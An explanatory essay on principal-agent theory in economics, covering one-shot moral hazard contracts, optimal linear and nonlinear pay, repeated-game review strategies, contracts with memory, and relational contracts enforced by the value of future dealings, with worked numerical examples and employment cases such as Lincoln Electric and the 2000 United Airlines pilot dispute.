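# Repeated principal-agent relationships under uncertainty: why real contracts differ from the one-shot model

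## The one-shot model and what it predicts

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, delegates work or decisions to another, the agent, who has their own interests or information. Employers delegate to employees, shareholders to managers, and patients to doctors. Economists began to model this relationship formally around 1970. In the version that became standard, the two parties meet once and sign one contract. The agent takes one action, the outcome depends partly on luck, and a court makes the principal pay whatever the contract prescribes for that outcome. Real delegation often lasts for years, under agreements that are simpler and vaguer than the model implies and that leave much to the principal's judgement. Several theories try to explain the difference, each by changing some assumption of the one-shot model.

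### Effort that the principal cannot see

Suppose a firm's owner hires a salesperson to visit customers in a distant town. The owner sees the month's sales but not the work behind them, and a good month may reflect either diligence or luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The agent's action is hidden, so pay can depend only on a noisy result. A different problem, hidden information, arises if the salesperson knows that the town's largest customer is about to close and the owner does not. In *The theory of contracts*, Hart and Holmstrom give the typical case of an expert manager. The owner can observe the manager's investment decisions but doesn't know the circumstances that would show whether they were good.

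Any contract the owner offers has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint is that the salesperson must expect to do at least as well as with their outside option, which is what they would have without the contract, such as a job elsewhere. The incentive constraint is that, given the pay on offer, the salesperson would choose the effort the owner is counting on.

Sometimes the owner can motivate the salesperson without making them bear unwelcome risk. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), lists the cases. If luck plays no part in sales, the owner can pay a fixed wage when sales reach the level that proper effort guarantees, and nothing otherwise. If the salesperson does not mind risk, they can rent the territory for a fee and keep the proceeds. And if slack effort sometimes produces results that proper effort never could, the owner can attach a heavy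 penalty to those results alone, which a diligent salesperson will never face. Outside these cases, motivating the salesperson conflicts with protecting them, because a flat salary gives them no reason to work and renting them the territory leaves them exposed to bad luck.

### The best linear contract

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version of the model with a simple answer to how far pay should depend on results. Output is y = a + ε, where a is the agent's effort and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is linear, w = s + by, with a salary s and a bonus rate b. Effort costs the agent c(a), and each further unit costs more than the one before. The agent is risk-averse, with utility function −exp(−r(w − c(a))), where r measures the degree of risk aversion. The principal cares only about average profit.

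With this utility function and normal noise, the agent values the whole package exactly as much as a sure payment of

s + ba − c(a) − ½rb²σ².

The last term is the price of risk. The principal expects (1 − b)a − s. Adding the two makes the salary cancel, since it only moves money from one party to the other, and leaves a total surplus of

a − c(a) − ½rb²σ².

The agent works up to the point where one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, c′(a) = b. A slightly higher bonus rate therefore raises effort by 1/c″ for each unit of b, where c″ measures how quickly the marginal cost of effort climbs. Every extra unit of effort adds 1 − b to the surplus, while the price of risk goes up by rbσ². At the best bonus rate the gain and the loss are equal, (1 − b)/c″ = rbσ², which gives

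b* = 1/(1 + rσ²c″).

The rate lies between zero (full insurance) and one (full incentive). It is lower when the agent dislikes risk more and when results are noisier. It is also lower when each additional unit of effort is much harder than the last, because the agent then responds little to a bonus.

Suppose that c(a) = a²/2, r = 0.5 and σ² = 2. Then c″ = 1, effort equals the bonus rate, and the surplus is b − b². This is zero under a flat salary, and also at a bonus rate of one, where the risk premium cancels the entire gain from effort. The best rate is b* = 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25. If the contract could specify effort, the principal would pay a fixed wage for a = 1 and the surplus would be 0.5. Hidden effort therefore halves the surplus, with 0.125 lost because the agent works less and 0.125 because the agent carries risk. The salary only divides what remains. If the agent's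 outside option is worth 0.1, the salary is 0.1 and the principal expects 0.15.

### Mirrlees's rare, severe punishment

Gibbons calls this solution "tidy but flawed". Its derivation assumes that pay is linear, but the principal can do better with nonlinear pay. James Mirrlees proved this in 1975, and the proof was published in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999).

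Under Mirrlees's single-step contract, the agent receives a good fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, which brings a severe punishment. The principal lowers the cutoff and raises the punishment together, so that the agent's incentive to work stays the same. If noise is normally distributed, a very low output is much more likely after slack effort than after hard work, and this ratio grows as output falls, until a bad result is almost proof of shirking. A diligent agent therefore runs hardly any risk of punishment, but the threat still keeps them diligent. The surplus can come arbitrarily close to the level the parties would reach if effort were visible, though it never reaches it. The argument requires punishments that can always get worse, which is why Holmström states it for utility that is unbounded below (the published abstract of Mirrlees's paper has "bounded", which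 does not fit).

The numbers from the linear example show how strange such a contract is. If the cutoff is six standard deviations below the average output under full effort, a fine of about 37, when average output is 1, is enough to keep the agent at full effort. An agent who works as intended would pay it about once in a billion periods. The surplus is 0.256, slightly higher than under the best linear contract. At ten standard deviations, the fine is about 101 and the surplus is 0.35.

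Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth larger than both parties believed when they signed. Under the linear contract, the surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Under the contract with the six-deviation cutoff, it falls to about −0.2, even if the agent learns the truth in time and works harder to avoid the fine. Hart and Holmstrom call Mirrlees's example the extreme case of "fine-tuning", meaning that the contract does well only if the parties know the preferences and the probabilities exactly.

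Less exotic optimal contracts share the defect. Suppose the agent chooses between high and low effort, and let f_H(y) and f_L(y) be the probability densities of output under each. If the principal wants high effort, and the agent's utility from money, u, is separate from the cost of effort, the best pay schedule w(y) satisfies

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(y)/f_H(y)],

where λ and μ are positive constants that come from the participation and incentive constraints. Output matters here only as evidence. Pay goes up when the result was likelier under high effort and down when it was likelier under low effort, as though the principal were a statistician trying to work out what the agent did. (Within the model there is nothing to work out, since the principal already knows which effort the contract will bring about.)

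In the one-shot model, the optimal contract can pay a salesperson less for selling more. If sales cluster around one level in good times and another in bad times, a higher figure can be worse evidence of effort than a lower one, because it may come from a good year in which the salesperson made little effort. Hart and Holmstrom show that almost any shape of pay schedule is optimal for some pattern of luck. The model is much more definite about which facts should affect pay. The contract should use every signal that adds information about effort, such as a colleague's sales or the state of the regional economy.

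### Predictions and practice

Read literally, then, the model leads to expectations about contracts that are easy to check against ordinary experience.

| | One-shot model | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pay formula | Intricate, tailored to the statistics of each job | Fixed pay, piece rates, plain commissions |
| Discretion | None, since the contract covers every outcome | Bonuses that depend on a supervisor's opinion |
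| Duties and enforcement | Exact terms, with full reliance on courts | Vague duties and much informal adjustment |
| Past and future dealings | No role | Renewal, promotion and dismissal |

Most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström notes. This is consistent with the theory, because the formula for b* gives a weak bonus wherever measurement is poor. It is harder to explain why pay formulas are so uniform. Hart and Holmstrom observe that sharecropping contracts, in which a tenant farmer pays the landlord a share of the crop, are almost always linear, although farming conditions vary enormously. If the model were right, the tenants' luck would have to follow similar statistical patterns everywhere. The cost of writing complicated contracts is presumably part of the reason, though Hart and Holmstrom doubt that it is the main one. Holmström and Paul Milgrom later showed that, under certain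 conditions, linear pay is optimal when the agent acts many times before payday.

Discretionary bonuses are harder for the one-shot model to explain. In that model, the principal gains nothing by paying such a bonus once the work is done, and the agent expects this, so the promise of a bonus gives the agent no incentive. Yet Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, has paid about half of a worker's compensation as a bonus based on the supervisor's view of the worker's cooperation, dependability and similar qualities. At Citicorp, part of a currency trader's bonus depended on what the bank's salespeople thought of the timing and terms of the trader's deals. Gibbons, who reports both cases, adds that such opinions may also determine promotions and continued employment in jobs with no incentive pay. Informality extends beyond employment. In a survey published in 1963, the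 legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that business people often dealt with one another with little regard to their legal rights.

Vague duties matter too, because an employer may depend heavily on work that no contract requires. The economist Jonathan Levin gives the example of a dispute at United Airlines in the summer of 2000, when pilots worked to the letter of their agreement. The fullest record comes from a later lawsuit between the airline and the pilots' union, *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International et al* (Lefkow, 2008), in which the federal judge also made findings about the earlier dispute. The pilots' contract came up for amendment in April 2000, and United had committed to seeking a new one that would take effect without a gap. When April ended with no deal, the union passed word to pilots to refuse voluntary overtime and stop waiving contract terms.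 Its publications urged them to "fly the contract".

Lefkow found that delays and cancellations stemming from pilots' actions rose dramatically from April and fell abruptly once the parties had agreed. In the weeks before the tentative deal of 26 August, United had to cancel about 3 percent of its flights because employees, especially pilots, refused to work extra days, and bookings dropped, according to CNNfn's *United, pilots reach accord* (2000). The deal gave pilots immediate raises of 21.5 to 28.5 percent, after a summer of more than 25,000 cancelled flights, according to CBS News' *United Pilots Make A Deal*.

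Not all of those cancellations reflect the gap between the written contract and normal working practice. The pilots blamed the airline for hiring too few people, and the union's witness in the later case mentioned weather and air traffic control. Lefkow also found that pilots went beyond declining favours by slowing pre-flight checks and refusing to depart with minor equipment problems. Still, United's schedule depended on extra flying that its pilots could decline, and the written agreement did not secure that flying when relations worsened.

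### What changes when the parties meet again

Hart and Holmstrom consider one defence of the model, which is that a richer unwritten understanding may supplement the simple written terms, so that the two together work like the complicated optimal contract. They object that one must then explain why anyone honours the unwritten part.

A result is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if a court can also establish it. The Citicorp salespeople could tell whether a trader had handled an order well, but a judge would have had little evidence either way. A formal contract, meaning terms that a court or other third party enforces, can use only verifiable facts that the parties describe in advance. Much of what an employer values either cannot be verified or cannot be described in advance.

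Repeated dealing can also make a promise credible. Suppose the salesperson either works, at a personal cost of 3, or shirks. Work brings the owner 10, and the owner has promised a bonus of 6 that no court will enforce. The owner decides whether to pay it after the work is done. If the salesperson shirks, both get their outside options, worth zero here.

| | Owner pays the bonus | Owner keeps the bonus |
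|---|---|---|
| Salesperson works | Owner 4, salesperson 3 | Owner 10, salesperson −3 |
| Salesperson shirks | No bonus due: 0 each | No bonus due: 0 each |

If the owner and the salesperson meet only once, the owner would keep the bonus, since that gives the owner a payoff of 10 rather than 4. The salesperson foresees this and shirks. Both end up with nothing, although both would have preferred that the salesperson work and the owner pay the bonus.

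If they meet every month with no fixed end, the salesperson can work as long as the owner has always paid, and stop for good after the first broken promise. The owner now has to choose between getting 10 once by breaking the promise and getting 4 this month and every later month by keeping it. The better choice depends on the discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the value today of one unit due next period, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends first. If the interest rate is i and the relationship ends after each period with probability q, then δ = (1 − q)/(1 + i), so 5 percent interest and a 10 percent chance of ending give a δ of about 0.86. Receiving 4 every period, starting now, is worth 4/(1 − δ), which is at least 10 when δ is 0.6 or more. An owner with a δ that high will pay the bonus, and the salesperson, expecting this, will work.

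A less patient owner can still credibly promise a smaller bonus. For a bonus B, the same comparison gives B ≤ 10δ, so at δ = 0.5 the owner would pay a promised bonus of 5 but not 6. The salesperson needs at least 3 for the work to be worthwhile. Below δ = 0.3, no bonus is both large enough for the salesperson and small enough that the owner would pay it, so cooperation fails.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A salesperson who expects never to receive a bonus will never work, and an owner who expects no work regardless has no reason to build a record of paying, so mutual distrust can also last forever. Patient parties can usually sustain many different divisions of the gains, and the theory alone does not determine which they will settle on. In this example, cooperation is impossible if both parties know which month is the last. The owner will not pay in that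 month, so the salesperson will not work in it. The owner then has no reason to pay the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

Economists have developed four explanations of why real agreements depart from the one-shot contract. In the theory of long enforceable contracts, a court still enforces the agreement, but the agreement covers many periods, so pay can depend on the history of results. The theory of relational contracts holds that the parties keep unenforceable promises because the future relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking those promises. Theories of renegotiation assume that the parties can replace agreed terms whenever both prefer new ones, which limits the promises and threats they can credibly write into the original contract. Theories of fairness hold that people return good treatment and punish bad treatment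 even when they gain nothing from it later.

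## First explanation: enforceable contracts that run over time

Economists who hold the first view keep most of the one-shot model, including the court that enforces pay based on results, but think the model is wrong to leave out time. A salesperson visits customers every week for years, and the owner can judge effort better from a year of sales than from one week's. A long contract can also spread the cost of a bad month over many later paydays, making the loss easier to bear. But someone who acts many times before payday has more ways to exploit a pay formula.

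### Judging a long run of results

An early model of this kind concerned petty offences rather than employment. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considered a tax authority that finds undeclared income and cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate. Suppose that even an honest taxpayer makes such a slip with probability α. If the authority meets the taxpayer only once, it must either punish honest slips or let evasion go free. If they meet repeatedly, it can consult the record. Under Rubinstein's rule, the authority punishes a new slip only if the share of slips in the previous t rounds exceeds α by more than

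√(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t), where k is greater than 1.

This tolerance has to shrink, but slowly. If it stayed fixed, a taxpayer could deliberately evade slightly more often than chance would explain, indefinitely, and almost never be punished. With no tolerance, bad luck would repeatedly push an honest taxpayer's record over the limit. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the average of many independent draws strays from its expected value. For α = 0.2 and k just above 1, the tolerance is about 7 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.8 points after 10,000. Taxpayers who care only about their long-run average then do best by never evading deliberately, and an honest taxpayer is punished only a finite number of times.

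The same idea can explain why insurers give discounts to clients with few past claims. In *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, Rubinstein and Yaari (1983) model a policy that covers all damage, so a client loses nothing this year by being careless. The insurer charges a low premium while the client's average claim stays close to what a careful client would file, and otherwise charges so much that the client would rather go uninsured. The client therefore takes care only because of the effect on later premiums. Unlike Mirrlees's contract, the scheme does not need punishments of unlimited severity, but it relies on the insurer keeping to its announced rule, which Rubinstein and Yaari assume.

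Both models use long-run averages, so a loss in the distant future counts as much as a loss today. Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) allows for impatience. In what Radner called a review strategy, the principal pays a fixed wage for R periods and counts the successes. An agent who works succeeds with probability a in each period. The agent passes the review with at least Ra − B successes, where B is a margin for bad luck, and a new review begins. An agent who falls short spends M periods under the terms of the one-shot contract, which are worse for both parties, before the next review.

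Radner let the margin B grow faster than the square root of the review length R but more slowly than R. In a long review, a diligent agent then almost never fails, and the slack that the margin permits becomes a tiny share of the total. He proved that sufficiently patient parties can come as close as they like to the outcome they would reach if effort were visible. His proof requires luck to be independent from one period to the next, so it would not cover an agent who learned something at the outset that affected every later period.

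In Radner's model, a court enforces only the pay announced for each period, not the review as a whole. The principal may therefore be tempted to cut a review short once the agent is far ahead and could stop trying. The agent deters this by threatening to return to one-shot behaviour. If the principal could commit to the whole scheme, as the first explanation supposes, the parties would still come close to efficiency. Four years earlier, *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) obtained a similar result for relationships with a known last period, but only by letting each party settle for a strategy slightly worse than the best available.

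### A review of 100 periods

Suppose a review lasts 100 periods, an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 when working and 0.5 when not, and the pass mark is 72 successes. An agent who always works averages 80 successes with a standard deviation of 4. The pass mark is two standard deviations below that average, so this agent passes 98.0 percent of the time. An agent who never works averages 50 successes and passes about six times in a million. A single period cannot distinguish the two agents as well, because a success is only 1.6 times as likely with effort as without.

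But agents who can see their running total can adjust their effort in response. The value of further effort depends on how close they are to the target, as the position after 90 periods shows.

| Successes after 90 periods | Chance of passing with effort in the last ten | Chance of passing without it |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 67.8% | 5.5% |
| 67 | 99.4% | 62.3% |
| 70 | Over 99.9% | 98.9% |
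| 72 | 100% | 100% |

With ten periods left in a review, an agent with 64 successes has a strong reason to work. An agent with 70 has little reason to, because working in all ten would raise the chance of passing by only about one percentage point. An agent with 61 has none, because it can no longer reach the 72 successes needed to pass. Diligent agents reach 72 in period 90 on average. If they stop working at that point, they pass exactly as often as before but idle for about ten periods per review, so the principal gets about three fewer successes.

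The penalty for failing a review must also be large. If an agent plans to work in all the other periods, skipping effort once lowers the chance of passing by only about 0.4 percentage points. To deter this, failing must be at least as bad for the agent as about 260 periods of effort. Radner therefore lengthened the penalty phase in proportion to the review phase.

A longer review measures effort more accurately. Over 10,000 periods, a pass mark of 7,840 leaves a margin of four standard deviations, which is only 1.6 percent of the number of periods. A diligent agent fails such a review about three times in 100,000. But a longer review also delays the loss from failing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss at the end of 100 periods is worth about 37 percent of its face value at the start, and a loss after 10,000 periods is worth practically nothing.

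Radner recognised that the agent might coast or give up, and suggested paying the agent a share of any successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls. Another remedy is to hide the running total, so that the agent never knows whether it is safe to stop. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) studied how much a principal gains by keeping such information private. They found that the gains are small when the parties are patient. The loss relative to full efficiency shrinks at the same rate as when everyone sees the results.

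*Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes* (1990) analyses a scheme that is closely related to the review and looks much like an ordinary job. The agent earns the same wage every period and keeps the job as long as cumulative results have not fallen too far below a standard rate. Fixed pay with the threat of dismissal, which looked like an absence of incentives in the one-shot model, can therefore be an incentive scheme.

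### Why pay should depend on past results

Patient parties can do well under review strategies, but these are not the best possible contracts. In *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985), William Rogerson found a condition that the best contract must satisfy. Georgiadis gives a short derivation in *Module 9*, a set of lecture notes.

An agent works for two years, with results q₁ in the first and q₂ in the second. Pay is w₁(q₁) in the first year and w₂(q₁, q₂) in the second. The agent spends each year's pay that year, and u is the utility of money. For simplicity, neither party discounts the second year.

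Take any first-year result and suppose the principal changes the contract slightly after it. First-year pay now gives the agent a little less utility, by an amount ε, and second-year pay gives ε more utility whatever happens in the second year. The agent's total utility from every plan of action is the same as before, so the agent still accepts the contract and still works. The principal saves about ε/u′(w₁) in the first year and pays out about ε/u′(w₂) more in the second. If the saving were larger than the average extra cost, the principal would make the change, and if it were smaller, the principal would make the opposite change. Under the best contract, the two must be equal:

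1/u′(w₁(q₁)) = E[1/u′(w₂(q₁, q₂)) | q₁].

Second-year pay must therefore depend on the first year's result. If it did not, the right-hand side would be the same after every first-year result, and so would first-year pay. The agent would then have no reason to work in the first year. Economists call this dependence on past results "memory". It arises even if first-year effort has no effect on second-year output, because spreading a reward over two years exposes a risk-averse agent to less risk than paying it all at once.

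With logarithmic utility, 1/u′(w) is just w, so first-year pay must equal the agent's expected second-year pay. Suppose again that success has probability 0.8 with effort and 0.5 without, that a year's effort lowers the agent's utility by 0.06 units, and that the agent could instead take an equally demanding job with a certain salary of 100. To make effort worthwhile, success must bring 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 more units of utility than failure. A principal who repeated the best one-year contract would pay 104.1 after a success and 85.2 after a failure in each year, but the best two-year contract is different.

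| First-year result | First-year pay | Second-year pay after success | Second-year pay after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 102.2 | 106.0 | 86.8 |
| Failure | 92.5 | 95.9 | 78.5 |

The agent receives half the reward for a good first year immediately and the other half as higher pay in the second year. Over the two years, the principal has to pay 0.46 more than the certain salary to compensate for risk, compared with 0.62 under a repeated one-year contract. This cuts the cost of risk by about a quarter, though that cost was already small in this example.

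The agent would like to save. Because pay in the second year is uncertain, Rogerson's condition implies that u′(w₁) is lower than the average of u′(w₂), so the agent would be better off moving a little money from the first year to the second. After a successful first year in the example, an extra unit of money is worth about 0.6 percent more to the agent in the second year than in the first. But the principal wants to prevent saving, because an agent with savings has less to fear from a bad result. According to the MIT course handout *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions*, the same conclusion holds with discounting and interest. The contract therefore works only if the principal can control how much the agent saves, which few employers can do.

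Some experimental evidence supports the argument for memory. *Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory*, by Nieken and Schmitz, reports a laboratory experiment with two periods that had no technological link. The findings were consistent with principals sometimes preferring a contract with memory. However, the experiment's two-period setting is very different from that of a firm managing employees over twenty years.

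### Promised utility

If every past result can affect pay, a contract for a whole career might need a different clause for every possible history. With just two possible results a year, there are more than a million possible histories over twenty years. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the principal can summarize the history in one number, the discounted utility the principal still owes the agent under the contract, which economists call promised utility. If two histories leave the agent with the same promised utility, the contract's terms can be the same from then on.

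Georgiadis sets out the case with two possible results. At the start of a period, the contract owes the agent U. It then specifies the utility from current pay after success or failure, u_H or u_L, and a new promise for the following period, U_H or U_L. Let effort cost c and raise the chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The agent works if

(u_H + δU_H) − (u_L + δU_L) ≥ c/(p₁ − p₀),

and the contract keeps its earlier promise if

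p₁(u_H + δU_H) + (1 − p₁)(u_L + δU_L) − c = U.

The principal picks the cheapest terms that meet these two conditions, then faces the same kind of problem next period with a new value of U. Success raises both the agent's current pay and the new promise.

With logarithmic utility and an endless relationship, the best contract delivers a share 1 − δ of the reward as current pay and the rest as promised utility. With the numbers from the two-year example and a discount factor δ of 0.95, the agent needs a reward of 0.2 units of utility for a success, of which only 0.01 units come now. Pay after a success is therefore about 1 percent higher than after a failure, and the difference persists on average in every later period, so the incentive resembles a small permanent raise more than an annual bonus. The one-year contract needed a gap of more than 20 percent.

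The method works only if the principal knows how the agent will respond to a given promise. An agent who has hidden savings, or whose earlier slacking still affects today's results, might respond differently. But Hopenhayn and Jarque found that Rogerson's condition still held for workers whose productivity may depend on a single hidden effort at the start.

Yuliy Sannikov translated the problem into continuous time in 2008. In his model, output accumulates with the agent's effort, plus random noise. The agent's promised utility rises or falls with every surprise in output, by enough to make the agent choose the intended effort. The relationship ends if the promise falls so low that the principal has nothing left to take away, or rises so high that the agent is too expensive to motivate and retires on a fixed income. Holmström considers this approach powerful and practical. He points to a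 later model of executive pay in which the company keeps part of a chief executive's wealth in escrow and adjusts its mix of debt and shares as news arrives.

### When only the total matters

Memory explains why past results affect raises, but it makes the simplicity of real contracts even harder to explain, because the best long-term contract is more complicated than the one-shot contract. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) reached the opposite conclusion by giving the agent more freedom within the year.

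In their model, a salesperson makes either one sale or none each day, and effort raises the chance of a sale. Luck is independent from day to day. The salesperson sees all earlier results before deciding how hard to work each day, and is paid at the end of the year based on the full record. Effort has a monetary cost, and the salesperson's utility is −exp(−rx), where x is pay minus the cost of effort over the whole year.

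The exponential form is what makes the days separable. If the salesperson has already earned x and expects to earn a further z, utility is

−exp(−r(x + z)) = exp(−rx) × [−exp(−rz)].

Past earnings multiply the value of every remaining plan by the same positive number, so they do not affect which plan is best. The owner therefore faces the same problem every day and offers the same contract, which pays a base amount s plus a bonus b for a sale. After T days and N sales, the salesperson receives Ts + bN, so pay is linear in total sales and does not depend on when the sales occurred.

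As the days become shorter, total sales approach a normal distribution whose mean depends on effort. Mirrlees found his contract in this same setting, but the best contract is now linear, and the one-shot model's formula for b* gives the right bonus rate without the assumption of linearity. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the agent's wide choice of strategies. A salesperson who watches the total grow can exploit a complicated pay formula, whereas a constant commission always offers the same reward for the next sale.

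This does not contradict Rogerson, because his agent spends money every year and benefits from smoother pay, while Holmstrom and Milgrom's salesperson spends it only at the end of the contract and is no more or less cautious after a good month. In reality, wealth affects how people feel about risk, and most people need to spend money before a contract ends. Gibbons considers the assumptions quite strong and finds the model more useful as a warning about gaming. Edmans and Gabaix derived similarly simple contracts without assuming exponential utility or normally distributed noise, for agents who see each period's luck before they act.

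### What people do near a quota

There is good evidence that people exploit thresholds and ceilings in pay. A salesperson who has met this month's target, or has no hope of meeting it, can delay an order so that it counts towards next month's. Paul Oyer's 1998 study compared sales at firms whose financial years end in different months, and found that manufacturers tended to sell more at the end of their own financial year and less at the start of the next. Company totals don't separate extra work from changes in the timing of orders, and executives with annual targets may also have contributed. Beth Asch's 1990 study of US Navy recruiters, which is closer to individual behaviour, found that they enlisted more people as the deadline for a prize approached and fewer after winning one.

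Managers can move profits as well as sales. Paul Healy found in 1985 that executives tended to choose accounting methods that deferred income when their bonuses had reached a ceiling or they were likely to miss the minimum for any bonus. At H.J. Heinz, division managers earned a bonus only if profits rose from the year before. Gibbons reports that they delivered steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the company. He also cites research on mutual funds, which attract far more new money for excellent results than they lose for poor ones. Managers of supposedly conservative funds responded by taking more risk.

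These studies support the prediction that incentives under nonlinear pay change with results to date, but they do not show that firms choose linear pay to avoid the problem. Many firms still use quotas despite the gaming, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not explain why.

### Linear pay for a principal who knows little

Contracts may also be simple for reasons unrelated to time. Gabriel Carroll argued in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) that linear pay is best for a principal who knows only some of the actions an agent could take. In his model, the principal meets the agent once and wants the contract with the best guaranteed result, whatever other actions are available to the agent. Both parties care only about average income, and the agent's pay cannot fall below zero.

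Suppose the principal knows of one project that produces 100 and costs the agent 25. If the agent receives half of output, the project gives the agent 50 − 25 = 25. The agent will choose a different project only if it also gives the agent at least 25 on average after costs, so half of its average output must be at least 25. The principal receives the other half, and so also gets at least 25 on average.

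A bonus for reaching a target offers much less protection. Suppose the agent gets 26 if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. If the known project is the only option, the agent chooses it and the principal keeps 74. But the agent might also have a costless gamble that produces 100 with a probability of 5 percent and nothing otherwise. The agent would choose the gamble, because it brings 1.3 on average, compared with 1 from the project after costs. The principal would then get only 3.7 on average. An agent on a half share would reject the gamble, because it would bring 2.5 on average, compared with 25 from the project.

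If the known project produces E on average and costs c, a contract that gives the agent a share α guarantees the principal (1 − α)(E − c/α). This guarantee is highest when α is √(c/E), which is one half in the example. Carroll proved that no other kind of contract has a higher guarantee. The linear contract protects the principal because it ties the two incomes together, so the agent cannot do well from an unforeseen action unless the principal does too.

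The two accounts of linear pay make different predictions. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best share depends on how noisy the results are and how much the agent dislikes risk. Carroll's formula contains neither, which better fits the uniformity of sharecropping contracts across very different farms. However, a landlord who plans for the worst case would have to be extremely cautious, and few landlords know so little about what tenants can do. Holmström admires the strength of Carroll's guarantee but thinks the approach has so far been harder to apply than the model he built with Milgrom. Both explanations can be true, since an employer may worry about quota gaming and about tricks nobody has thought of yet.

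### Replacing one long contract with many short ones

Many employers and suppliers sign for only a year or two at a time, which may seem odd if the best contract covers a whole career. In the two-year example, an employee who succeeds in the first year is owed average pay of 102.2 in the second, but under a new contract negotiated at that point, the employer could match the outside job at an average cost of 100.3. An employee who fails in the first year would have to accept an average of 92.5, although a guaranteed 100 is available elsewhere. After either outcome, the long contract binds both parties to terms that one of them would like to escape, and courts are generally unwilling to force an employee to stay.

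James Malcomson and Frans Spinnewyn showed in *The Multiperiod Principal-Agent Problem* (1988) that a long contract does better than a series of short ones only if it commits someone to a future payoff below what a new contract would give them. Saving and borrowing can often replace this commitment. The employer pays the entire reward for a good first year at once, and the employee saves part of it. After a bad year, the employee draws on savings or borrows. The bank balance carries the effects of the first year into the second, as the promises in a long contract would. The employer must be able to see the balance, since hidden savings would change the employee's incentives.

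Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, set out general conditions under which short contracts do as well as a long one. Whenever the parties sign again, they must have the same information about future work and each other's preferences, and every result that could still affect pay must already be available. There must also be no outcome that both parties could improve on, because a long contract might threaten such an outcome, but the parties would drop the threat when they signed a new contract. If the agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal, even separate one-period contracts can be enough. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, proved that short contracts the parties can renegotiate achieve the long-term optimum if the parties have conflicting objectives, can transfer enough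 money between them, and hold no relevant private information when they sign.

These conditions can hold when the agent's effort is hidden in each period, provided that one period's work and preferences do not affect the next. They fail when the agent has hidden information about their own ability or costs, because an agent who knows that the job is easy will be reluctant to reveal this if it leads to a tougher contract next year. This is known as the ratchet effect. The conditions also fail if the parties renegotiate after the agent has worked but before the results are known.

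The equivalence makes contract length a poor test of the first explanation. A firm that hires people on one-year contracts may get everything a thirty-year contract could offer, if its employees have savings and neither side knows much that the other doesn't.

### What the court has to verify

All these contracts depend on a record that a judge could check. Without one, the employer in the two-year example could report a successful first year as a failure, and would then pay 92.5 instead of 102.2 and owe less in the second year too. Employees have little reason to rely on a promise of future utility if their employer controls the score. The same problem applies to a review with a pass mark of 72.

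Simple sales may be easy to check, but the qualities that Lincoln Electric rewards with discretionary bonuses are not. A court cannot verify a supervisor's opinion of those qualities, however many periods the contract covers. A long contract also gives the supervisor no role, because a principal bound by the best such contract has nothing left to decide once the results are known. Gibbons goes further and assumes that no court can enforce pay based on an employee's total contribution, because easily counted things, such as units produced, are only part of it.

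MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) therefore started from the opposite assumption about courts. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) describes their model of employment, in which a court can establish whether someone had a job but not how well they did it. The firm and the employee can both see the quality of the work, but any bonus for it has to be one the firm would choose to pay.

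## Second explanation: promises enforced by the value of the relationship

On the relational view, real agreements differ from the one-shot model mainly because courts cannot enforce the most important aspects of performance. For example, a firm can only promise to reward a designer's good work, so the designer has to judge whether the firm will still want to pay once the work is done.

### From repeat customers to employees

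Early models of promises enforced by future business concerned sellers and their customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will honour a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that sellers care only about money. They also assumed that buyers cannot judge the product before they buy it, but afterwards tell every other buyer what they got, at no cost.

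Klein and Leffler showed that even such perfect gossip is not enough to keep sellers honest. In a competitive market the price only just covers costs, so an honest seller earns nothing extra from future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. Selling shoddy goods at the full price, however, brings a quick profit. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, so the better product disappears from the market.

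A higher price solves the problem. Suppose a good product costs 6 to make and a bad one costs 4, so a seller gains 2 by cheating once. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an extra profit of 0.1 on every future sale is also worth 2 today. If the price is above 6.1 and cheating would not increase sales, the seller does better by staying honest. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages partly because customers trusted them with precious metals. To explain why new sellers do not compete the extra profit away, they argue that sellers compete by spending money they cannot recover, for instance on advertising, and that a seller who has sunk money into a brand has more to lose by cheating.

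*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies similar reasoning to jobs. An employer can dismiss a worker caught shirking, but dismissal is no punishment if the worker can immediately find an equally good job. Each employer therefore has a reason to pay more than the others. When all of them raise wages, pay exceeds the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one, and the risk of unemployment then deters shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz concluded that imperfect monitoring makes unemployment necessary in equilibrium. Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for a wage that motivates workers by making their jobs worth keeping.

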